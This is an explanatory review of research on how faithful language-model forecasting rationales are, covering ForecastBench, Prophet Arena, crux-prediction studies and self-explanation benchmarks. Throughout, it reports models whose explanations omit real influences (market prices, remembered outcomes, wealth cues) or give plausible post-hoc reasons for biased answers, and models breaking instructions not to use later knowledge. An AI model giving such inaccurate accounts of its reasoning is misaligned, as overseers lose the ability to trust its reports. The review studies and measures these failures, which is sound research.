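Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For each one, the prompt normally includes the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before the forecast is due. ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models on the same questions without that number. Comparing the forecasts made with and without it amounts to a large insertion test of the price, although ForecastBench set this up to measure accuracy.

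In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the results as of August 2026. Across 2,916 matched pairs, the price improved 29 of the 30 runs, and it improved the median run by 15.66 points on the Brier Index (higher is better).

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price from the prompt | 70.9 |
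| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models did hardly better than someone who always answers 0.5 and scores 50. With it, they did much better, but they would have done better still by copying it. Their own adjustments made the forecasts worse on average. (The comparison is approximate, because it assumes that the questions in these runs were typical of the whole pool.)

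These scores also give a minimum for how far the price moved the forecasts. One index point is a change of 0.01 in √B, where B is the average Brier score. This square root is the distance between a set of forecasts and the outcomes, if distance means the root of the average squared difference. Forecasts can't get closer to the outcomes by some distance without moving at least that far themselves:

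√(average of (p₁ − p₀)²) ≥ √B₀ − √B₁ ≈ 0.157,

where p₀ and B₀ are the forecasts and Brier score without the price, and p₁ and B₁ are those with it. In the median run, then, the price moved the forecasts by at least 16 percentage points or so. The bound is rough, because ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty. Still, that is about three times the 5-point shift that counted as an influence when researchers removed articles from the Eternis model's prompts. A faithful rationale for such a forecast would have to mention the price.

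Relying on the price is often sensible. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which studies markets on the words companies will use in earnings calls, reports that models were better calibrated when they treated the market probability as a baseline to evaluate. Good systems can also improve on the price. Alur and colleagues report that their system, with access to the price, had a Brier score of 0.075 on market questions from an early ForecastBench study, better than the 0.096 of the price itself and the 0.109 of the study's best language model, which also had the price in its prompt.

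Few systems have scored better than the market price they were given. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. Both had attracted attention before the analysis, so it's reasonable to test them without the correction, and both then scored significantly better than the price.

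### Why resemblance doesn't show copying

Good Judgment, replying to the claim that AI had matched superforecasters, pointed out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Dominus found correlations above 0.95 in 77 of 531 sets of forecasts. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. These figures alone don't show that the systems copied the price.

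One reason is that the questions make high correlations easy to get. About half of them have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. If the market puts an event at 1%, any competent forecaster will probably give a number close to that. Suppose the prices have a standard deviation of σ across questions, and a forecaster differs from them by errors that have nothing to do with the price and have a standard deviation of τ. The correlation is then

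r = σ / √(σ² + τ²).

With an illustrative σ of 0.35, a forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 still has a correlation of 0.96. For a correlation of 0.994, the standard deviation of the errors would have to be only about 0.04. A correlation that high is more suspicious, but two forecasters who read the same news could still agree this closely on questions that are nearly settled.

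Another reason is that the source of the number is often unknown. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, and their systems may look up a later price than the one ForecastBench supplies. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that human forecasts can also reach a model through its training data or search results. A model may therefore have access to a market price even if its prompt doesn't include one.

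A forecast can also depend heavily on the market price without being close to it. If a model starts from a price of 0.90 and habitually hedges down to 0.75, its forecast is 15 points from the price but still based on it. The only way to measure this dependence is to change or remove the price.

### Whether rationales give the price as a reason

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives every model the same news summaries and the current prices from the prediction market Kalshi. The prompt calls for a three-sentence rationale that explains how the model weighed the information. It also includes the instruction "you should not rely on market data alone".

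The forecasts generally stayed close to the market prices, apart from the caution near 0 and 1 described earlier. In a test on 100 events, giving models the news as well as market data made them only slightly more accurate on average, but it made the results less variable. The news may still have changed individual forecasts without making them more accurate.

Two sample rationales concern a football match between Real Madrid and the Saudi club Al Hilal. Kalshi's prices were about 74% for a Madrid win, 15% for a draw and 14% for Al Hilal. GPT-4o's forecast was 70%, 20% and 10%. Its rationale included the line "Market predictions strongly back Real Madrid" and attributed slight adjustments to problems with Madrid's lineup and a new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash's forecast was 79%, 13% and 8%, and its rationale cited "consistent expert analysis, betting odds, and market data".

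Both rationales mention the market, but GPT-4o's is more useful because it presents the forecast as an adjustment to what the market and other sources indicated. A reader can't tell from Gemini's whether the market contributed most of the forecast or almost none of it. The redundancy problem from the removal tests also applies here, so deleting the Kalshi price might not settle the question, because some of the news summaries also reported betting odds.

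Two examples are too few to show how often rationales mention the market price, and there doesn't seem to be a published count. Superforecasters sometimes mention it, as in a ForecastBench rationale quoted by Dominus: "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A count for language models would be fairly easy to make, because ForecastBench already runs the same questions with and without the price.

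The test would begin by measuring how much weight the forecast gives to the price. If p₀ is the forecast without the price, p₁ the forecast with it and q the price, the weight is

w = (p₁ − p₀) / (q − p₀).

In the rate cut example, the forecast was 0.45 without the market price and 0.70 with it. If the price was 0.75, w is 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. A weight of 1 means the forecast moved all the way to the price, and 0 means it did not move. When the price is close to p₀, the formula divides by a number near zero and the result is useless.

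A better version would give the model different prices in different runs. If raising the price from 0.55 to 0.75 raises the average forecast from 0.53 to 0.70, the weight is 0.17/0.20 = 0.85. This also controls for the effect of merely having a price in the prompt. The researcher would need several runs at each price to rule out noise. They would also have to remove betting odds from the news and block prediction-market websites from searches, as Alur and colleagues did for the largest of these sites.

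A judge who doesn't know the weights would then read each rationale and record whether the price appears in it and, if so, whether as a minor reason or the main one. If the price has a high weight but doesn't appear, the rationale has left out an influence on the forecast. The researcher could also look for cases where the model claims to rely on the market but its forecast hardly responds to the price. Running the test with and without Prophet Arena's instruction about market data would be worthwhile, since a model might follow that instruction by relying less on the price or merely by writing less about it.

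Software can probably do most of the reading needed to check whether rationales mention market prices. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 labelled sentences in news stories according to whether they cited prediction-market odds. When it labelled a sentence as citing odds, a human annotator agreed 98.7% of the time. But the annotator checked only sentences that the model had flagged, so the result doesn't show how many mentions the model missed. Missed mentions matter more here, because each one could make a rationale seem to leave out an influence that it actually mentions.

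### Remembered outcomes

Researchers often test forecasters on past events because the outcomes are already known. If an outcome appeared in the model's training data, the model can forecast it accurately from memory and write a rationale that appears to derive the forecast from the evidence. That rationale may be plausible and contain only true facts.

Models can report their memories in a rationale when prompted to, but those memories may be false. In one Prophet Arena experiment, the prompt asked models to use any memory they had of 100 events from before October 2023. When asked which song topped the American chart on July 13, 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right song and wrote that it recalled the song's debut at number one, though the chart it remembered was for July 15. But almost all the answers it claimed to recall about weather and politics were wrong, while GPT-5 was right about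 every event in economics and politics that it claimed to recall.

A more common approach is to tell the model not to use later knowledge. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether this works by asking three models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, to forecast American interest rates, inflation and economic growth a year ahead. Each prompt gave the latest figures for all three indicators and told the model not to use any other knowledge from after a cutoff date three years earlier.

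Eliseev and Seleznev ran each prompt in two versions. One gave the real date, such as November 15, 2008, and the other kept the same figures and cutoff but changed the date to February 15, 2030. If the model follows the instruction, it has the same information about the economy in both versions, so the forecasts should have the same distribution. They collected 100 forecasts per version for each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. The distributions differed significantly for every model and every variable, even after a strict correction for the number of dates. The gaps were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic.

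Their examples show why reading a rationale is a poor way to check whether a model is relying on memory. The figures for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. When given the real date, all three models usually interpreted these figures as the start of a recession and made lower forecasts. Kimi-K2 often cited events from after the cutoff, which showed that it was using memory. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations were much harder to fault. For instance, it argued that such a low interest rate suggested that recession was a bigger danger than inflation. But when the date was 2030, it treated inflation as the bigger danger, given the same figures.

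When the date changed, the model drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. The date evidently affected how the model interpreted the figures, but the 2008 explanation doesn't mention this. Someone who read only that explanation would have no reason to doubt it, because the argument is reasonable and contains no forbidden facts.

This doesn't prove that the models remembered the outcome. The financial crisis was already under way by November 2008, so a model could have reached a gloomy forecast from what it knew about 2006 to 2008. The prompt banned that information, but any forecaster at the time would have had it. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran a second test with the cutoff moved up to the forecast date. The distributions still differed, but the difference could come from either the newly allowed background or memory of what followed. There was some direct evidence of memory,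 though it was rare in the responses that the researchers read. When the date in the prompt was August 15, 2008, Qwen3 based an inflation forecast for a year later partly on the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

The models might also respond to the year 2030 itself. To check, the researchers compared forecasts for different future dates. These usually differed much less than the real and fake versions did, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season and a few of its other results could be due to the date alone. There is therefore strong evidence that these models break the instruction, but only suggestive evidence that they use the outcomes. All three were non-reasoning models, and the newest reasoning models may not behave the same way.

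Remembered outcomes can also distort comparisons between models. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from the prediction site Manifold, without letting them search. On the full set of older questions, the frontier models appeared 35.8% better than small models. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended, the gap was only 8.9%.

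Much of the apparent advantage may therefore have come from knowing more of the answers. But the two sets contain different questions, and 94 is a small sample. Frontier models may also have known more relevant background to the older questions, which would be a legitimate advantage. Still, when researchers study rationales on past events, a strong model could produce both better forecasts and better arguments simply because it remembered the outcomes and then found good reasons for them.

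The reliable way to rule out remembered outcomes is to have models forecast events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench, Metaculus and Prophet Arena's main benchmark do. Remembered outcomes can still influence forecasts in backtests, including many that companies use to develop their systems.

### Questions asked the other way round

The wording of a question can also influence an answer without appearing in the explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,834 pairs of factual questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. The prompts contained no added hints, and each of 15 frontier models answered every question ten times with step-by-step reasoning.

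In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, usually reasoning correctly that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat is in the Southern. It also answered no to the reversed question in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks acceptable alone, but a model that accepted the hemisphere argument should have answered yes to the reversed question.

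Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the error matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. A larger budget raised Sonnet's rate slightly. With that budget, it invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had declined to answer with the smaller one.

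Some of these contradictions might arise because reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls. If it gives a film's release date as 1994 in one run and 1996 in another, and reasons correctly from each, both rationales could be faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues think this can't explain most cases, because the recalled facts tended to change in whichever direction supported the favoured answer. They acknowledge that they haven't established the cause definitively.

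The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but they may not hold for probabilities. A slight preference for yes will rarely reverse a model's answer to a factual question it understands, but it can easily add five points to every forecast.

The equivalent check for a forecaster is to ask for the probability of an event and, in a separate run, for the probability that it won't happen. Call these p and p°. They should add up to 1. Suppose the model puts a rate cut at 0.60 and no rate cut at 0.55. The second answer implies a 0.45 chance of a cut, so the wording alone has moved the forecast by 15 points. If the model leans equally towards yes in both versions, its bias is

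(p + p° − 1) / 2 = 0.075.

The two rationales might cite the same news and differ only in which parts they stress. Neither is likely to mention that the model favours whichever outcome the question proposes.

Prophet Arena includes an experiment of this kind on 100 events. For five models, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* combined the two answers into one forecast, (p + 1 − p°)/2. This would have changed nothing if the answers had always summed to 1, but it improved calibration for four of the five models, which supports the suspicion that models lean towards yes. The improvements were small, and averaging any two runs removes some noise, which may explain part of them. But for all five models, the combined forecasts were also slightly better calibrated than an average over four differently worded prompts that all asked for the probability of yes, which is modest evidence that the lean is real.

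In another consistency check from the same benchmark, exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, and the models' probabilities added up to about 1 more than 99% of the time. However, the prompt listed all the outcomes together and the model assigned all the probabilities in one response, so it could adjust them to add up. A model can pass that check and still give contradictory forecasts to two people who ask opposite versions of a question on the same day. To detect such contradictions, a researcher has to ask the two versions in separate runs, enough times to rule out ordinary variation, and compare the rationales as well as the probabilities.

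## Whether models know what would change their forecasts

In the tests so far, researchers looked for influences that a model had left out of its rationale. A user could also ask the model, before it forecasts the rate cut, which facts will matter most. The model might answer that its forecast depends on whether inflation falls below 2% by February. A factual sub-question like this, whose answer could change the forecast, is a *crux*. If models could name their cruxes reliably, people would know what to research before relying on a forecast and which news should make them ask for a new one.

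### Three ways to find cruxes

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know what would change their forecasts. They define a crux as a sub-question on which a model's rollouts disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. One of their forecasting questions was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. If every rollout assumes that the airline has enough cash, whether it does isn't a crux under this definition, however important it is.

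Their most thorough method compares many rollouts on the same question. A language model reads every pair of rollouts and lists the factual questions on which the two take different sides, so nine rollouts require 36 comparisons. The two methods that use less compute are to ask a model for the cruxes before it has seen any rollout, and to have a model read a single rollout and list the facts its forecast relies on. Reber and colleagues checked how well the lists from these two methods matched the one from many rollouts.

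The study used 59 games from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, and 15 questions from Metaculus. For basketball, a system first wrote three scouting reports on each team, in the styles of a traditional analyst, a statistical forecaster and a specialist in matchups. In each rollout, the model read one report per team, giving nine possible combinations per game. GPT-5.4-nano wrote the forecasts and also named the cruxes in advance. It was given all six reports when it named the cruxes, so it had all the evidence that any of its forecasts would use.

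The Metaculus test was much less fair to the model naming cruxes in advance. GPT-5-nano forecast each question in about 30 rollouts, each with its own web searches. A different model, GPT-5.4, had to name the cruxes from the question text alone. In the Frontier case, the rollouts disagreed about a bankruptcy-risk score and a rival airline's recent restructuring, both found through search. GPT-5.4 could have named those only from what it learned in training. The evidence on whether a model knows its own cruxes therefore comes from the basketball games.

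### Comparing the lists

Two cruxes can mean the same thing in different words, so Reber and colleagues' main rule is that two cruxes match if answering one would necessarily answer the other. A small model scored each pair by this rule, and a clustering algorithm grouped those that scored as similar. They compared 25 cruxes from each list, or the whole list if it was shorter. With 25 from each, the algorithm produced an average of 20.5 clusters per basketball game and 5.2 per Metaculus question.

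The *overlap* is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both lists. This number is hard to interpret alone, because a cluster with one crux can never contain both kinds, and a very large cluster nearly always will. The researchers therefore kept the clusters fixed, shuffled the labels that recorded which list each crux came from, and calculated the overlap again. With 25 cruxes from each list, the chance that a cluster of c cruxes contains both kinds after shuffling is

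1 − 2 × C(25, c) / C(50, c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. This is 0 for a cluster of one, 51% for two, 77% for three and 95% for five. The average over all the clusters is the *permutation baseline*.

| | Overlap with the list from many rollouts | Permutation baseline | Below their own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 55 of 59 games |
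| Basketball, from one rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% | 47 of 59 games |
| Metaculus, named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% | 13 of 15 questions |
| Metaculus, from one rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% | 2 of 15 questions |

The cruxes named in advance matched far less often than shuffled labels would. That baseline is a higher standard than random guessing, because it is roughly the overlap to expect if both lists were random samples from the same pool of cruxes. A model that guessed at random, for instance by listing cruxes from some other game, would probably have an overlap close to zero. The result shows that the two lists differ systematically, but an overlap of 13.4% could still include some foresight.

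A single rollout did better than the cruxes named in advance, but it also missed many cruxes. For that comparison, the researchers removed any crux that came from a pair including the chosen rollout. In basketball, one rollout yielded about 12 cruxes, which matched 28.6% of the cruxes from the other rollouts. A random sample of the same size matched 37.8%. The 25 cruxes named in advance matched 25.7%, although that list was about twice as long.

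On Metaculus, the cruxes from one rollout did about as well as a random sample. This is weak evidence that one rollout is enough, because there were only 15 questions and the clusters were so broad that almost any list would have matched most of them.

Comparing rollouts in pairs may not be necessary. When Reber and colleagues listed the cruxes of each basketball rollout separately and pooled the lists, the overlap was 28.2%, just below the baseline of 30.8%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having more rollouts, and nine may still be too few. The number of distinct cruxes per game rose from 4 with two rollouts to 28 with nine and was not levelling off.

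### Why the lists differ

One possible explanation is that the model named the right subjects too vaguely. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux it named in advance was "Does free-throw performance become a decisive factor?", while its rollouts differed on whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. In basketball, 91% of the cruxes from many rollouts included a specific value, compared with 32% of those named in advance.

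When Reber and colleagues asked the model for more specific cruxes, 97% of its answers stated a value. The overlap stayed at about 17%, and its gap below the baseline shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points only because the baseline fell. Vagueness therefore doesn't explain most of the mismatch.

The scouting reports are a more serious problem. Each rollout read only one of the three reports on each team, so two rollouts could differ over a fact because one report included it and another didn't. The number of turnovers in an earlier game, for example, is on record, so a model given all six reports has little reason to predict disagreement about it. Someone who asks for cruxes in advance probably also wants to know about things that are still uncertain, such as whether a player will recover from an injury.

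It's also unclear how well the software matched cruxes across the two lists. The researchers checked it against a language model's verdicts on 2,000 pairs. The model labeled only 34 of them as matches, and the software grouped about two thirds of those together. Only three of the 34 paired a crux named in advance with one from the rollouts, which is too few to measure accuracy on the pairs that determine the result. If the software tends to miss matches between a general question and a specific one, the gap would look larger than it is.

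The direction of the result seems solid, though, because it held in all 27 combinations of three models naming the cruxes, three models extracting them, and three definitions of a match. Its size is much less certain, since asking for a second set of cruxes in advance changed the Metaculus gap by about ten points.

The same experiments test self-knowledge more directly. A model with special knowledge of how it forecasts should predict its own cruxes better than another model's. Reber and colleagues found that models were at most marginally better at predicting their own.

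### Disagreement and influence

A disagreement between rollouts doesn't prove that the disputed fact influenced the forecast. Two rollouts can disagree about turnovers and give the same probability because neither gave turnovers any weight. The extracted cruxes are a model's estimate of which facts might have changed the conclusion if the answer had been different, but nobody changed the answers and ran the forecasts again. Every crux also counts equally in the overlap, so missing a trivial one lowers the overlap as much as missing one that would move the forecast by 20 points.

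A fact can also influence every rollout without causing any disagreement. If every rollout on the rate cut relies on the same market price, that price can't be a crux by this definition. A model that predicted its forecast would depend mostly on the market price would be right but get no credit.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that models don't foresee where their rollouts will disagree, but weaker evidence that they don't know what would change their forecasts. An insertion test would measure the latter directly. The researcher would ask the model for its cruxes and collect a second set by comparing rollouts. For each crux in both sets, they would run the forecast once with a yes to the crux in the prompt and once with a no, and measure how far the probability moves. If the cruxes named in advance moved the forecast more, the model would have named the more useful ones, even though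 the two sets overlap poorly.

### Cruxes that move a market

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, do weigh cruxes by their effect, though they measure the effect on a prediction market rather than on the model's own forecast. They use the *value of information*, which is how much learning the answer to a crux is expected to reduce uncertainty about the main question. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the probability p,

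H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. If the answer to the crux will be yes with probability q, and the main probability will then be p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no, the value of information is

H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀).

In the earlier example, the governor's speech had a 60% chance of raising the probability of a rate cut from 0.70 to 0.90 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0.40. Learning what the governor said would reduce uncertainty about the cut by an average of 0.88 − 0.6 × 0.47 − 0.4 × 0.97, or about 0.21 bits. A crux with an answer that would move the forecast dramatically can yield a much smaller average reduction if that answer is very unlikely.

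A market reveals only what happens after the answer that actually occurs, so the researchers can't calculate this for a single crux. They instead score each crux by how far the price moved, from p before the answer to p′ after it:

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

If prices behave like rational beliefs, the average of these scores over many cruxes equals the average value of information.

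Eight models each named one crux for each of 293 Polymarket questions. They received up to ten news articles, and the crux had to be something that would be settled within the next 30 days. Another language model then searched the news to find when each crux was settled, and software compared the average market price in the 24 hours before and after that time. A crux that nobody could settle scored zero.

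The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. Picking a random moment within the 30 days scored 0.007, nearly half as much, and picking the moment of the largest price move in hindsight scored 0.129. On a question priced at 0.50, these scores correspond to price moves to about 0.57, 0.55 and 0.71, respectively. No model could be expected to reach the hindsight score, because some large moves come from events that nobody could have foreseen.

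Three of the eight models scored significantly better than random timing, but Dai and colleagues did not correct for running eight tests. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.006, and two of the three would fail it, since their reported p-values were between 0.01 and 0.05. More capable models tended to name better cruxes. The correlation between the scores and a general index of capability was 0.90, but it comes from only eight models, and the confidence intervals of their scores overlap heavily.

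The score also depends as much on timing as on choosing the right subject. One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would both arrest and charge one. These cover essentially the same uncertainty, but their scores were very different. Police arrested two suspects on October 25 and the market moved, so Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek's scored 0.002 because the charges came four days later, when the price already reflected the arrests.

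Unrelated news can also move the price, and the method can't separate its effect from the crux's. A second experiment partly avoids this problem by giving three other models the same questions, along with a crux and its eventual answer. With Claude's cruxes, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176, so the cruxes contained useful information.

None of this shows whether a model knows what would change its own forecast. A model might correctly name an event that moves the market, then barely change its own forecast when the event happens. The small models in EvolveCast responded this weakly to real headlines. The second experiment could easily be adapted to test self-knowledge by giving the answer to the model that named the crux instead of to other models. A researcher could also give that model both possible answers in separate runs, which is impossible with a market, and calculate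 the value of information for it directly.

### Explanations that help predict a model's answers

Evidence from outside forecasting is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for one patient and gives the patient's age as the decisive factor. An observer who believes this explanation should expect a different answer for a much younger but otherwise identical patient. If the model gives the same answer, its explanation was misleading.

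The observer in their experiment was another language model. It read a case and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. If the observer's accuracy was A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the *Normalized Simulatability Gain* is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. A gain of 100% means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanation, 0% means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made the predictions worse.

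The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The cases came mostly from real records on subjects such as diabetes, income and employees leaving a company, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Averaged over five observers, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% across models, so every model's explanations helped. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes.

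Part of the remaining gap comes from variation between runs, which no explanation could predict. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, while observers using its explanations scored 35.6%. So most of the gap comes from the explanations or from how observers used them.

A more serious objection is that any sensible explanation might help an observer, whether or not it describes what the model did. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

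| | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations helped the observer significantly more, in the statistical sense, in every family. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But another model's explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit apparently came from seeing a good reason for the answer, which another model could supply equally well. That reason may often have been the first model's actual reason too, since good models probably weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways.

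In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. One question described a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

These tasks are much simpler than forecasting. Each case is a short list of features, all given in the prompt, and the answer is one of two options. A model that forecasts from news reads long articles that may repeat or contradict each other. Removing one article might move its forecast from 0.70 to 0.62, which a yes-or-no test would count as no change.

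The method would still work with probabilities. An observer could read a forecast and predict what it would be if a certain article were removed, both with and without seeing the rationale. If the observer's average squared error is E₀ without the rationale and E₁ with it, the equivalent score is 1 − E₁/E₀. A researcher who has already run a removal test has the necessary forecasts and would only have to add the observer.

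### What matters and what gets mentioned

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, more directly compare what influences a model's answers with what its explanations imply influenced them. They divide each question into concepts, such as a patient's symptoms or a job applicant's age. For each concept, GPT-4o rewrites the question with that concept changed or removed, and the model under test answers each version 50 times. The concept's causal effect is how much the distribution of answers changes. The researchers also count how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two measures across its concepts.

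A score of 1 means that the more a concept matters, the more often the explanations mention it. These are the average scores, with 90% intervals:

| | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The scores are all positive, so the explanations tended to mention what mattered, but some of the omissions were serious. One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival at hospital had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

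Researchers asked GPT-4o which of two men helping at a bake sale, one rich and one low-income, was incompetent. It almost always answered that this couldn't be determined, explaining that the behaviour described was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The behaviour was just as ambiguous, so the information about wealth must have contributed to the model's caution, but none of its explanations included this.

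The scores are imprecise because each column is based on only 30 questions. All three models are now old, and the bias questions come from a set designed to provoke unfaithful explanations. The correlation also does not depend on how large the effects are, so if the model is almost certain of an answer and no concept changes it much, the score depends on tiny differences that may be noise. For GPT-4o on the cheerleading question, the same three concepts had effects between 0.02 and 0.04.

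This design is closer to a forecasting test than the one by Mayne and colleagues, since it resembles the removal tests on news articles and trial protocols. The results are also similar to Shen's, in which the passages a model cited mattered only slightly more than random ones. But a few facts often determine the correct answer to an exam question, so it should be easier to identify what mattered there than in a forecast based on many weak clues.

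*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind, covering 62 models from eight families. The researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into everyday reasoning questions and recorded whether the word changed the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Earlier word-insertion tests checked only whether explanations mentioned the words that changed the answer, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the entire question every time.

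Siegel and colleagues therefore use the correlation between whether an inserted word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose that 10 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 8 of those 10 but also 30 of the other 90. The mention rate for words that change the answer is 80%, but the correlation is only 0.29. If a model mentioned every word, its explanations would give the reader no useful information and there would be no correlation.

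The same problem affects the insertion tests on forecasters. In the experiment with one misleading article per question, the Eternis model's traces mentioned the article on 97% of the questions where the forecast followed it, but also on 90% of those where the forecast resisted it. A mention alone is therefore weak evidence that the article moved the forecast. The reader also has to check whether the article is accepted or dismissed in the trace.

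Within each family, larger models had more faithful explanations. The models ranged from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for the largest systems. Mayne and colleagues found a similar rise with size among the Qwen models but no clear trend among the commercial ones. In *Walk the Talk?*, the oldest model had the highest scores.

Siegel and colleagues suggest caution about their own result because, if a problem has only one natural solution, a capable model will probably use it, and a plausible explanation will be faithful without any self-knowledge. This could also explain why another model's explanations worked so well in the experiment on predicting answers. Forecasting questions often have several natural approaches. A forecaster can reach 0.70 from a market price, a base rate or a speech, and a plausible account of one approach may be false if the model used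 another. Favourable results on simpler tasks are therefore likely to overstate how faithful forecasting rationales are.

### Stated weights in models and people

People have trouble reporting what influenced them too, and psychologists have studied this since long before language models. In a typical experiment, a person judges many cases that vary in the same few *cues*, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The researcher then fits a formula like

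judgement = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ + error,

where each x is a cue and each b is the weight the person apparently gave it. This method is known as policy capturing. The researcher also asks the person how much each cue mattered and compares the answers with the fitted weights.

The stated weights are informative but usually less accurate than the fitted ones. In *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979), fitted weights reproduced people's judgements better than their stated weights did. This is partly to be expected, because the fitted weights come from those judgements. But when people described an essentially linear policy, in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the judgement, their stated weights gave nearly the same predictions as the fitted ones.

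Another test is whether people recognize their own policy. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) describes an experiment in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from a set that included other doctors'. They recognized the policies they had stated no better than the ones the researchers had fitted to their decisions.

A mismatch between stated and fitted weights doesn't always mean that people lack insight. Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that these studies compare two reconstructions, one from statistics and one from the person's own description, and either could be wrong. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied two stockbrokers who rated shares on 11 factors, and found that the importance each gave to one factor depended substantially on the others.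 A broker who described this correctly could look mistaken when compared with a formula that gives each factor one fixed weight.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran this kind of experiment on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They trained the models on the choices of 100 imaginary characters, each with random preferences about five features of something, such as the ceiling height and natural light of a flat. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights behind them. The models then made new choices for each character, and the researchers used these to estimate how heavily the models weighed each feature. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models what weights they were using.

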